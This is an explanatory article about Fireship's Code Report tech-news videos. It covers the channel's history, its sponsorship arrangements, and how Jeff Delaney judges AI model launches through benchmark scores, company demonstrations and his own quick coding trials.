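# The Code Report: Fireship's AI News Videos for Programmers

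## What The Code Report is, how an episode is built and who pays for it

The Code Report is a series of short, joking news videos for programmers on Fireship, the YouTube channel that Jeff Delaney started in 2017. A typical episode covers one piece of technology news in a few minutes. Since 2023 much of that news has been about large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which people use to answer questions and write code. Fireship has more than four million subscribers, and Delaney has covered some launches within a day. According to PrometheusRoot's *Fireship (Jeff Delaney)*, a short, admiring profile, many working developers first hear about new things from the channel. That is plausible given the size of the audience, though nobody seems to have measured it.

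### From Firebase tutorials to AI news

Delaney wanted to be a pilot and then an accountant before he taught himself web development, according to the description of Honeypot's *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023), a short film about him. As a consultant, he came to work mainly with two Google products: Angular, a framework for building web applications, and Firebase, a hosted database with related services. According to Patterson's *Fireship.io*, a summary of a podcast interview with Delaney, he started the channel because he noticed there was little teaching material on Angular and Firebase, and he was already using both for clients. YesPress' *Jeff Delaney* dates the first upload to 7 April 2017, when the channel was called Angular Firebase. Google later made Delaney a Google Developer Expert, its title for outside specialists, after a member of its Firebase staff nominated him.

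Delaney adopted the name Fireship in 2019 because, according to Patterson, he wanted to cover more than two products. He probably made the switch between late November 2018, when his video descriptions still linked to angularfirebase.com, and April 2019, when they linked to fireship.io, based on the copies on the analytics site LunarCrush. At the end of 2019 he began "100 Seconds of Code", a series that explains one language, tool or idea in about that time.

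The news videos came later still. The oldest video tagged #TheCodeReport in LunarCrush's listing dates from 26 March 2022 and is about running Linux on an Apple laptop. Another, from August 2022, covers the launch of the web framework Astro. The listing is weighted towards popular videos, so an earlier episode may well exist, but the series dates back to at least March 2022 and did not start as an AI show.

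PrometheusRoot describes the series as "dominated by AI" since 2023. In a March 2023 episode, transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube (2023), Delaney said he kept telling himself he was done with AI videos, but "some crazy new thing" came out every other day. "Dominated" is a little strong, because in 2024 he also used the series' tag for videos on the arrest of Telegram's chief executive, a $96,000 hosting bill and new features in CSS, the language for styling web pages.

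### How Delaney makes a video

Delaney explained his method in a video made when the channel had a little over 400,000 subscribers, before The Code Report existed. GoTranscript's *How I Built a Successful YouTube Channel with Programming Tutorials (Full Transcript)* has the full text. For a tutorial, he writes working code first. He then records the narration without a script, straight into the editing program and almost a sentence at a time, keeping the takes he likes and joining them together. He often finishes the whole narration before adding any pictures. Each graphic stays on screen for one to five seconds, and he does not show his face.

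He also assumes that most viewers are intermediate-level developers, so he leaves out the basics. This accounts for much of the videos' speed and some of the difficulty other viewers have in following them. For example, he doesn't explain what an API is (a way for one program to use another, here for a developer's program to use a model).

Ideally, the last step before publication is to take a long break or sleep on it, then watch the video critically. That is good advice for a tutorial, but there is hardly time for it when a video covers yesterday's launch.

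### The GPT-4 episode, step by step

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Delaney's episode is dated the next day. The episode runs to about 1,100 words. VoiceTube's transcript is machine-made and gets some names wrong, but the episode's structure is clear from it.

Delaney opens with the date, the name of the series and the news, in one breath. He calls GPT-4 "by far the most savage generative text model" he has ever spoken to, says he is afraid that he has just become obsolete, and promises seven things that viewers need to know:

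1. **What it is and who can use it.** Paying ChatGPT users have it at once, while developers who want the API must join a waitlist. Microsoft's Bing Chat and the language app Duolingo already run on it.
2. **It is smarter.** Here Delaney draws on OpenAI's paper. GPT-4 passed the bar exam for lawyers in the top 10% of candidates, where its predecessor came in the bottom 10%. On programming puzzles it solves the easy ones and mostly fails the medium and hard ones.
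3. **It can read more.** The limit on input rises to 25,000 words, from about 3,000. Delaney's own trial comes in here.
4. **It accepts images.** The example is a rough sketch of a website that the model turns into a working page.
5. **It has drawbacks.** GPT-4 is noticeably slower than other models, and it is likely to be expensive for anyone who feeds it a lot of text.
6. **Its politics and its refusals.** GPT-4 writes a poem in praise of Donald Trump, which people had complained that ChatGPT would not do, but it is also stricter about forbidden requests.
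7. **Developers can give it a system message**, a standing instruction that sets its persona. A model that insists the earth is flat serves as the demonstration.

The exam results in the second item are an early example of the benchmark scores that fill later episodes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks used to compare models by score, and on launch day nearly all the scores come from the model's maker. Delaney repeats these scores without checking them, though he includes the unflattering one on programming puzzles. He compares GPT-4 to the chess engines of the early 1990s, which good players could still beat, though they no longer could ten years later.

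The most informative part is the trial, in which Delaney asked GPT-4 for a tutorial on signals, a feature that Angular's developers had only just announced. The first answer was wrong, which he calls understandable because the model's training data ended in 2021. He then pasted the feature's README, its introductory document, into his request and asked again. The second answer was a "near perfect tutorial", but it contained a hallucination, meaning a false statement or an invented item that a model presents as real. In this case the model invented a software package called "signals". Delaney expects such errors to become rarer as developers write their documentation with AI in mind.

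This is a better test than its length suggests. Delaney built his channel on Angular, so he could judge the answer at a glance, while most reviewers would have had to trust it. He also chose a feature newer than the training data, so the model could not simply have memorised an existing tutorial, and he tried it with and without the document, which shows that the document made the difference. But the test covers only one feature and one pasted document. "Near perfect" is his own impression, and he doesn't say whether he ran the code. The invented package is also a significant flaw in a tutorial, because a beginner following it would have looked for something to install that Angular does not need.

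He ran another quick trial in the opposite direction, giving GPT-4 five functions he had written and asking it to document them. It did "a pretty good job". He concludes from this that humans hardly need to write documentation any more. Five functions are weak evidence for such a broad claim, though he may not mean it entirely seriously.

Delaney's verdict on GPT-4 is very favourable. He says the new features "change everything" and that the model is already good enough to teach a new library if given the documentation. His main reservations are its price, its speed and its performance on harder programming puzzles. The episode ends with a mock farewell rather than a rating or a separate verdict. In it, Delaney declares the programming teacher obsolete and compares himself to a dial-up connection in a world of 5G towers. He then jokingly advertises his own AI prompting masterclass, which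 will go on sale at an absurd price as soon as GPT-4 has finished writing it. He signs off with "This has been the code report", thanks viewers for watching and says he will see them in the next one, "maybe". Apart from the series name and the "maybe", he was already closing videos this way years earlier.

### What fits into four minutes

An episode like this runs about four minutes, which leaves room for what the product is, who can get it, what its maker reports about it, what it costs and one or two things Delaney tried. That is most of what a programmer needs to decide whether to spend an evening trying the model. About sixty of the 1,100 words cover the Angular trial, and about as many cover the drawbacks.

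One day after a launch, few outsiders have had time to rerun the maker's tests, and nobody has used the model for a month on a large project, so an episode released then can't include those results. A day is long enough to repeat a trial twenty times and see how often the invented package comes back, but the format leaves no room to show this because a graphic stays on screen for five seconds at most.

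Compression also makes the episodes less precise. Delaney says that a token, the unit OpenAI uses to charge for text, is roughly one word. OpenAI's own rule of thumb is about three quarters of an English word, so a developer who budgeted on Delaney's figure would underestimate the cost. He also says that GPT-4 is 82% more likely to deny a forbidden request, whereas OpenAI said it was 82% less likely to respond to one. These are different quantities. If an older model answered 10 such requests in 100 and a new one answers 2, the answers have fallen by 80% while the refusals have risen only from 90 to 98. Neither error changes the verdict, and one would expect such errors from someone working fast without a script, but a viewer who wants to use a number from an episode should check its original source.

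### The audience

Fireship has 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views, according to Electrify, a company that invests in YouTube channels and has had a stake in Fireship since 2024. The tracking site WizTracker lists 3.33 million subscribers and 483 million views from 674 videos, but its count is undated and evidently older.

LunarCrush measures single videos in "engagements", which are not the same as views. It counts 3 million for the December 2023 episode on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral that anyone could download and run. It counts 1.9 million for a March 2025 episode on "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write a program from loose instructions, and 1.2 million for an October 2024 episode on Claude, the model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The channel's most popular programming language tutorials have similar or slightly higher figures (3.8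 million for C, 3.1 million for Python), but they have been online since 2021.

The State of JavaScript, a yearly survey of web developers, gives a better idea of who watches Fireship than subscriber counts do. In 2022 Fireship ranked first among video creators with 15,363 responses, against 5,557 for the channel in third place, according to State of JS's *Middelen*, the Dutch version of that year's page on learning resources. The English page for 2024, State of JS's *Resources*, again ranks Fireship first. The 2025 edition of State of JS's *Resources* calls Fireship, Theo and The Primeagen "firmly entrenched" as the top three, but warns that the rankings can depend heavily on which creators told their viewers about the survey. That edition drew 13,002 responses, and Devographics' *About* (2026), from the group that runs the survey, describes it as a snapshot of a specific subset of developers.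 The results suggest that Fireship is very well known among JavaScript programmers who answer surveys, but they don't show whether it is equally well known among professional C++ programmers.

### Courses, sponsors and Electrify

For years Fireship steadily promoted its own product, a paid membership called Fireship PRO that opens the full courses on fireship.io. Most descriptions in LunarCrush's listing link to it, usually with a discount code. In 2020 Fireship also had a quiz app and asked viewers to sponsor Delaney for a dollar.

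Delaney also had outside sponsors. In July 2021 he published a short tutorial on the database MongoDB and wrote under it that he had collaborated with the company's team "to prioritize this video but I had full creative control of the content". This is his clearest public statement on editorial independence, and it concedes that the company had a say in which video came first. In the same years he labelled some videos as not sponsored, and under a list of new databases in February 2023 he added that no company had paid to be on it.

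By 2025 the sponsors were often selling AI coding tools, in videos about AI or the industry around it. LunarCrush's listing includes these:

| Date | Subject of the video | Sponsor | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 models | Augment | AI coding assistant |
| 6 August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Genie 3 | Warp | Command-line terminal with AI agents |
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI's Sora 2 video model | Blitzy | Code generation for large companies |
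| 7 October 2025 | OpenAI's developer conference | JetBrains | Junie, a coding agent |
| 21 October 2025 | Outage at Amazon's cloud service | Traycer | Tool for directing coding agents |

None of these sponsors made the model under discussion, which would be the most important conflict of interest. But a company selling a coding agent still benefits if programmers think coding agents are worth having. Other sponsors have different interests. CodeRabbit advertised in a video it sponsored in September 2025 that its tool catches "AI slop code", so it benefits when viewers use AI to write programs but distrust the results. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that treats risks from advanced AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, sponsored the January 2025 episode on the year's trends.

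Sometimes the sponsor is more closely tied to the subject. In March 2025 Delaney built a whole application on the database Postgres in a video sponsored by Neon, which sells hosted Postgres. Viewers could see the connection because it comes first in the video's description, but this kind of recommendation deserves more skepticism than a verdict on a Google model in a video that advertises a terminal.

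Six Code Report episodes from 2024 in the listing, including the one on Claude, have no sponsor at the top of the description. But from January 2025, a sponsor's link there is close to standard for Fireship's news videos.

The timing fits Electrify's arrival. The London company started in 2021 and raised $85 million from the private equity fund Capital D in 2023, according to Tubefilter's *Electrify raises $85 million to invest in long-form YouTube content* (2023). Tubefilter reports that Electrify usually takes a stake of around 50% in a channel, with the stated aim of at least tripling its revenue and profit. According to Electrify's page for potential partners, *We scale creator businesses*, it takes a majority stake, the creator remains "the creative lead", and its commercial team runs sponsorships from briefing and approvals to performance reports. It delivered more than 500 sponsored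 videos across its channels in 2025. Selling sponsorships on that scale would explain why they became routine on Fireship, though Delaney had sponsors long before and may have wanted more anyway.

Those are general terms, and Electrify has published less about Fireship in particular. Electrify's *Our creators* says that the company partnered with Delaney in 2024 and has since been "developing new content, strengthening the team" and taking the brand to other platforms. It gives no ownership percentage, so it is unclear whether Delaney still owns most of Fireship. Electrify's promise of creative control is also a standard one, and Delaney made his statement about MongoDB three years before the deal.

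In 2026 Electrify also partnered with Rowan Cheung, founder of The Rundown, which publishes a daily AI newsletter and sells courses. Electrify now earns money from two outlets that do better when AI news is exciting. That isn't evidence of a slant in any given video, and Fireship had turned to covering AI before Electrify invested.

### The series since 2025

Fireship has largely stopped tagging episodes as The Code Report. In LunarCrush's listing, the latest video tagged #thecodereport is the Llama 4 episode of 8 April 2025. A September 2025 video on the automation tool n8n has the shorter tag #codereport, and most others after April have only general tags such as #coding and #tech. By late January 2026, at least some videos linked to a new site, fireship.dev, instead of Fireship PRO, with the line "Brain food for developers".

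It is less clear whether the spoken date line and sign-off were also dropped. WordSpike's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary of a Fireship video from January 2026, still introduces Fireship as "host of Code Report". The program may have taken the name from the narration, which would mean part of the old formula was still in use, but a summary is weak evidence for exact words. Without the date line or sign-off to identify them, the later videos are best called Fireship news videos.

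The video in that summary is over nine minutes long, more than twice the length of the GPT-4 episode, but it is an atypical episode, a yearly round-up of ten trends. The mix of subjects has changed less than the labels. Summify's *Fireship* lists titles from January to March 2026 that include news about the AI agent OpenClaw and AI's effect on subscription software companies. Between these videos, Fireship still published 100-second tutorials on .NET, Bun and TanStack Start.

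## How it checks benchmark scores, demonstrations and marketing claims

In the GPT-4 episode, Delaney repeated OpenAI's exam results without checking them. He was much harder on Google nine months later. On 6 December 2023, Google presented Gemini, its family of models to rival GPT-4, with a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. Google also published a chart that put the largest version, Gemini Ultra, ahead of GPT-4. In Fireship's *The Gemini Lie* (2023), a four-minute episode dated 8 December, Delaney compared both the video and the chart with Google's own technical documents.

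### The Gemini demonstration

The episode opens with a faked demonstration. Delaney claims that, after calling a few people, he can now use a model called "Gemini Ultra Venti Supreme Pro Max". He shows it an object, and a voice identifies it as a nuclear warhead and cheerfully offers to help him build one. He then admits that he has no access to Gemini Ultra and that he "tricked you through the power of video". The parody quickly shows that such a video is easy to fake, because viewers have just watched a smooth conversation with an AI that never took place. To find out what Google had done in its own video, though, Delaney needed the blog post that Google published with it.

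In Google's video, Gemini identifies the game a person is playing as rock, paper, scissors. The post *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) describes the actual procedure. Chen, a creative director at Google, put three hand positions into one still image and typed a question that ended "Hint: it's a game." When he showed Gemini only the fist, its output described a person knocking on a wooden door.

Delaney gave the same image and prompt to GPT-4, which also recognised the game, so the rock-paper-scissors scene was no evidence of a lead for Gemini. He then tried a harder item from the post, a row of hand signals that spell out a secret message. GPT-4 failed and guessed that it might be American Sign Language. Chen wrote that Gemini had solved this one, but he did not publish the answer or the number of attempts, so outsiders couldn't verify the claim. Delaney deserves credit for reporting GPT-4's failure,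 which weakened his case.

He missed a better example in the game where Gemini follows a ball under three cups, which he mentions in his introduction but doesn't come back to. According to Chen's post, Gemini first received the rules and two worked examples, with the ball's position written out after each swap, and then had to work out one more swap. This is much further from following a live game than the hint about rock, paper, scissors was. Chen also admits that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused Gemini.

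Delaney noticed the discrepancy after Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, whom Tech.co's *Did Google Really Fake Its Hands-on Gemini AI Video?* credits with spotting it first. The article quotes the note under Google's video, which disclosed reduced latency and shortened outputs. It also quotes Google's explanation to The Verge that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like". On 11 December the Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video at a conference, according to Robison's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023). She said "The video is completely real" and added that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened some parts.

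Hsiao's reply would rebut a claim that Google invented the answers, but critics mainly complained that Gemini seemed to respond to live video and speech when it had received still images and typed text. The blog post disclosed these inputs, but the note under the video didn't. Delaney mentions the post "to Google's credit" and calls the company "totally transparent" about the editing. His evidence supports calling the video misleading, but the word "lie" in his title goes further than anything he says in the episode.

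### The MMLU score

Google also announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, against 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Delaney noticed that the two models had been tested under different conditions.

GPT-4's score came from a 5-shot test, in which the model sees five solved examples before each question. Gemini Ultra's came from CoT@32, in which the model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agree, the most common answer counts. Otherwise, the test uses the model's most probable answer without any written reasoning. Google tuned the required level of agreement for each model on a separate set of questions.

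The technical report, Google's *Gemini* (2023), has scores for both models under both methods. Its appendix adds two further comparisons, which Delaney doesn't mention:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT@32, as described above | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
| 32 chains of reasoning, no fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 |
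| One direct answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, barely |

Google's headline comparison gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points. The lead shrinks to 2.75 points if both models use CoT@32, and GPT-4 leads by 2.7 on the 5-shot test. Delaney correctly reports GPT-4's CoT@32 score (87.29%) and Gemini's 5-shot score (83.7%), and he points out that the website, unlike the report, compares scores from different prompting methods. He calls Gemini's 5-shot score "well below" GPT-4's, although that gap is about the same size as Gemini's lead under CoT@32.

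The appendix would have supported his case. Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 under only one of the four methods, and Google's researchers proposed that method. They did also tune it for GPT-4, and they published the results that were worse for Gemini. Still, a programmer comparing the two models' general knowledge should have concluded that they were close.

Delaney makes one real mistake here when he explains CoT@32 as "up to 32 intermediate reasoning steps" before the model selects an answer. The 32 refers to complete attempts at the question, each of which can have any number of steps. In most cases, Gemini Ultra's final answer was the most common one among those attempts. Delaney's explanation implies that it got a better score by thinking for longer. 32 attempts take far more computing than the single answer an ordinary user gets, so the correct explanation would have made Google's headline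 look even less relevant to his viewers.

He also jokingly exaggerates when he says that, according to Google's own paper, the benchmarks are "mid at best". Google's researchers warn that leaked test questions may affect the scores and ask for better benchmarks, but say the existing ones still give an indication of what a model can do.

### Whether to distrust benchmarks altogether

Delaney concludes that people should never trust benchmarks, particularly when they don't come from a neutral third party. "The only true way to evaluate AI is to vibe with it," he says, meaning that people should use a model and go by their impression. They couldn't do that with Gemini Ultra, which Google didn't plan to release until the next year, so the benchmark scores were most of the evidence that anyone outside Google had.

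A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 is a good test of his advice because it concerned Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by a third party, LMArena. Anyone can enter a prompt there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Llama 4 Maverick had gone straight to second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added that he had missed a phrase in Meta's announcement. The rating of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released.

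Fireship called Llama 4 "mindblowing" in the title of its 8 April video and asked whether it had cheated, according to LunarCrush's listing. The question was fair. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) quoted the same day, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". LMArena then tested the public version of the model, Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. The customised version's rating was therefore of little use to programmers who downloaded Maverick, whether or not Meta had cheated.

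But the dispute also casts doubt on Delaney's alternative. Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Its ratings come from thousands of people doing roughly what he recommends, trying a model and saying whether they like the answer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of these comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. If that style can sway thousands of voters, it can probably also sway a programmer trying out a model for an evening.

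Meta had another advantage. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that it had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that companies with this kind of access could choose to publish only their best score. Selecting the best score inflates it even if the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so the count of Meta's variants comes partly from a competitor.

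### Leaked questions and what a score can still show

A different weakness of fixed tests such as MMLU is that their questions get into training data. According to *MMBench-Live* (2026), Meta's researchers found in 2023 that more than 16% of MMLU's questions had leaked this way. Gemini's results include an example of how training data can affect a score. Delaney jokes that Gemini Ultra only fell short at "completing each other's sentences", probably referring to its loss to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text. Google's researchers found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag's training questions brought Gemini Ultra to 96.0%, compared with the 87.8% in the main table, which was measured under slightly different conditions.

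AI companies try to remove copies of test questions from training data, but they usually search only for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that set the same task in different words. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its makers publish. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. The researchers found at least one such match for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from Codeforces, a programming competition site. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

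They then measured the effect by training models on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. At a realistic rate of about four such items in 10,000, scores rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions the models hadn't seen reworded. In their wider experiments, scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so the models had improved on the test without getting much better at the skill it measures. This is good evidence that rewording can inflate a score, but it doesn't show how much real MuSR scores are inflated, because the researchers wrote the reworded questions themselves and found none in the Olmo data they searched. Olmo 3 also scored little better than chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, so a lack of improvement there is less informative.

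Some scores are still informative. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a score's value depends on the benchmark's age, exposure and difficulty, and that hard questions which have not leaked carry much of the remaining information. Google's report allows a rough comparison of this kind. On HumanEval, a public set of Python problems from 2021, Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 by 74.4% to 67.0%. On Natural2Code, a new set that Google had kept off the web, it won by only 74.9% to 73.9%. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference, but so may Google's use of OpenAI's older published GPT-4 score for HumanEval and its own November 2023 test of GPT-4 for Natural2Code. Delaney left out these results, which were arguably the most useful numbers in the report for Fireship's audience.

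A good benchmark is also far more precise than a personal trial. If a model answers 85% of a certain type of question correctly, chance will typically move its score by about 11 points in either direction on a ten-question test, but by only about one point on a thousand-question test. Delaney's two image prompts could therefore show that GPT-4 was able to recognise the game, but they couldn't detect a three-point lead for either model. He also couldn't have judged answers in law, medicine and physics as well as he judged the Angular tutorial. The advantage of a personal trial is that it can use the programmer's own code, which no public benchmark contains. It makes sense to use benchmarks to pick two or three candidates and then try those on real work.

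### DeepSeek's cheap model

Delaney was less demanding a year later, in The Code Report's *DeepSeek R1 Disrupts Big Tech and Shocks Wall Street* (27 January 2025). R1 is an open-weights reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so anyone can download its trained parameters. He says it beats OpenAI's o1, wins on key benchmarks and, more importantly, "passes my vibe test", though he doesn't say what he asked it. He tells viewers that R1 "cost less than $10 million" and, twice, that it was a side project.

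The cost figure probably comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in the report that this covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. Because the figure covers only chip rental, it also excludes researchers' salaries. Nor does it include the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek said in September 2025 had cost $294,000.

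"Less than $10 million" is therefore right for the final training of both models together, but it is not the total cost of developing R1, which is not public. Delaney treats it as the total when he says the project "cost very little money to produce" and contrasts it with the billions investors are putting into AI. Those billions also pay for data centres, staff and failed experiments. He had caught Google making a similar mismatched comparison, and the caveat was as easy to find in DeepSeek's report as the 5-shot score had been in Google's.

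Delaney jokes about R1's silence on the Tiananmen protests of 1989, but he accepts DeepSeek's benchmark wins while remarking that OpenAI "had the answers in advance" in maths, probably a reference to FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for and could see. Other episodes are no more consistent. He repeated OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and used Anthropic's own table in his Claude 3 episode, but the description of his July 2025 video on xAI's Grok 4 mocks Elon Musk's "trust me bro" benchmarks. These are only a few episodes, but loyalty to a country or company doesn't seem to explain which claims he checks. More likely, he checks a claim when people are already arguing about it. Doubts about Gemini's video and Llama 4's rating were already in the news, while the news in January 2025 was that DeepSeek had built R1 cheaply.

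### Fireship's own titles

Delaney makes fun of companies that oversell their products, and then gives his videos titles that do the same. LunarCrush's listing for 2025 includes these:

- Google's image model, known as Nano Banana, "just killed Photoshop" (29 August).
- OpenAI "just made your entire tech stack obsolete" (7 October), about a set of new features for developers.
- Amazon "just released its Cursor killer" (16 July), about a rival to the AI code editor Cursor.
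- TikTok had a "React Native killer" (6 March), about a framework for building phone apps.

The video descriptions are much more careful than the titles. Below the Photoshop title, Fireship asks how good the model is "in the real world". Fireship writes that OpenAI's features "could change the way developers build" applications, a much weaker claim than that they make everything else obsolete. In the Amazon description, Fireship asks whether programmers will really switch from Cursor.

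One can defend the titles as jokes that imitate the way tech companies exaggerate. Regular viewers have seen enough supposed killers to know that Photoshop will survive the latest one. This defence works less well for people who are new to the channel or only scroll past, because plenty of other channels use the same words seriously. Delaney exposes the fake Gemini conversation within half a minute, but he can't clarify a title for someone who doesn't click on it.

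## How it tests a model and reaches a quick verdict

As an alternative to benchmarks, Delaney gives a new model a programming task that it is unlikely to have memorised and compares the result with what rival models wrote. He mostly takes these tasks from web development, where he can judge the answer himself. He usually asks for a program once and judges that result. He calls this "in a single shot", which is unrelated to the 5-shot tests on MMLU.

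### Claude 3 and Delaney's own library

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In the next day's episode of The Code Report (2024), Delaney first goes through Anthropic's benchmark table. He says Opus, the largest, beats GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on "every major benchmark", although he soon mentions a maths test that Gemini Ultra won. The coding scores impress him most, especially because even the small Haiku beat the bigger rivals.

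He was less careful with this table than he had been with Google's three months earlier. Like Google, Anthropic used the HumanEval score that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year before. OpenAI had updated the model since then, and Anthropic noted under the table that others had reported higher scores for a newer version. Opus's lead over the GPT-4 that viewers were using was probably smaller than the table showed.

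Delaney then tried "a bunch of different examples" and describes the one that impressed him most. He asked for code that used an obscure library he had written for Svelte, a framework for building web pages. Claude wrote nearly perfect code on its first attempt, which no other model had done. GPT-4 ignored the library and wrote "total nonsense". Gemini did better but mixed in invented code in the style of React, a more popular framework. Delaney concludes from this that Claude is "way better at not hallucinating", though a test with one library is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

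It is also unclear what the library test measures. Delaney had pasted in documentation when he asked GPT-4 about Angular signals, but he doesn't mention doing so here, and GPT-4's answer suggests that he didn't. Without documentation, a model can hardly write correct code for an obscure library unless its training data included the library or something very similar. Claude probably did well partly because it recalled rare code better, which is useful to anyone who works with unpopular packages but isn't the same as solving a new problem.

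His other trial was closer to a normal working session. He gave Claude about ten prompts, some with images, for one application built with Next.js, a React framework. Claude kept track of the earlier prompts, explained its code well and each time produced code he could paste straight into the project. He doesn't say what the application did or whether he gave GPT-4 the same prompts, so the trial shows that Claude was useful but not that it was better than GPT-4.

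The drawbacks he lists are mostly about the product around the model. Opus cost $20 a month, and he was already paying for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Claude couldn't generate images, watch videos or search the web, and it had no plugins. He also complains about its refusals. He concludes that Claude is "likely the best coding AI out there right now", and the "likely" is appropriate. Three weeks later Opus overtook GPT-4 for first place on Chatbot Arena, which fits his verdict, although Arena voters were judging answers to all kinds of questions, not just code.

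### Llama 3.1 and the runes test

Four months later, Delaney was less impressed with a model that had similarly good benchmark scores. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and the next day's episode of The Code Report (2024) covers its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on most benchmarks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, on some. Delaney says that "benchmarks lie" and tries the model himself.

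He calls Llama "arguably open source" and explains why that is only partly true. Llama is an open-weights model, so people can run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data, but Meta did not publish the training data. Its licence also requires any company whose app has more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Delaney is wrong to say that viewers can look at the code Meta used to train the model, which he describes as only 300 lines long. The short file he seems to mean defines the model's structure and runs it after training. Meta had trained Llama on 16,000 Nvidia chips, and outsiders couldn't have repeated the training with the published code, even if they had the data and the money.

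He also tried and failed to run the largest version at home on an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best consumer graphics card. The download was 230 gigabytes and the card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so he would have needed about ten cards just to hold the weights. This copy was already compressed to about 4.5 bits per parameter. At the usual 16 bits, the model's 405 billion parameters would take up 810 gigabytes. Delaney could have worked out beforehand that the model wouldn't fit, but the failed attempt quickly shows that it is too big for a typical home computer. He jokes that developers can now pay a cloud company to rent its chips instead of paying OpenAI.

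For the coding test, he asked Llama to build an application in Svelte 5 with runes, which are markers that tell Svelte which values to watch so that the page updates when they change. Svelte 5 was then available only as a public preview. Delaney calls this his favourite test for new models and says that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed it in one attempt. Llama "failed pretty miserably" and didn't seem to know that runes existed.

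Training dates probably explain part of this result. Svelte's developers announced runes in September 2023. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in April 2024, so Claude's data could include about seven months of articles and example code on runes, and Llama's only about three. Delaney could have separated knowledge from ability by pasting the documentation into a second request, as he did in the GPT-4 episode. Whatever the reason, a programmer who wanted to use Svelte 5 that summer would have cared that Claude could already write it.

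Delaney bases his overall verdict on more than runes. He finds Llama decent at coding but "clearly behind" Claude, and good at poetry and fiction but not the best. He also passes on early reactions from "random weirdos on the internet", who found the big model disappointing and the smaller ones impressive. He claims that AI companies have reached a plateau but praises Meta for releasing the weights. LunarCrush gives the episode's title as "Zuck's new Llama is a beast", which is much more favorable to the model than his test results.

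### What one attempt can show

Suppose that one model succeeds at 70% of tasks like these and another at 50%, and Delaney gives each of them the same task once. There is a 35% chance that only the better model passes (0.7 × 0.5) and a 15% chance that only the weaker one does (0.3 × 0.5). In the remaining 50% of cases, both pass or both fail, so the test doesn't show which is better. He would need roughly 35 separate tasks for the better model to have a 95% chance of passing more of them than the weaker one.

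A single attempt per model works much better when the gap between the models is large. If one model succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, a single attempt by each ranks them correctly 81% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. The library test may have reflected such a gap, since one answer was nearly perfect and another was nonsense. But Delaney chose it from several examples because it impressed him, and if someone tries enough tasks, even two equally good models will differ sharply on one of them.

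The ten Next.js prompts are weaker evidence than they look, because prompts within one project aren't independent. They share the same code and framework, so a model that gets the second prompt right will probably get the third right too. If the prompts were independent, ten successes would put Claude's true success rate above about 74% with 95% confidence, since a model with a 74% rate would get ten out of ten only about 5% of the time. Ten prompts in ten different projects would have shown much more.

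Even so, there is a good case for testing models this way. Delaney's tasks resemble what programmers want from a model, such as Svelte applications and working Next.js code. The main weakness of the public benchmarks was that AI companies might have trained on the exact questions, which is unlikely with his tasks because they are new. He can also judge the code, since he knows every function in his own library and can recognize an invented one even if it looks plausible.

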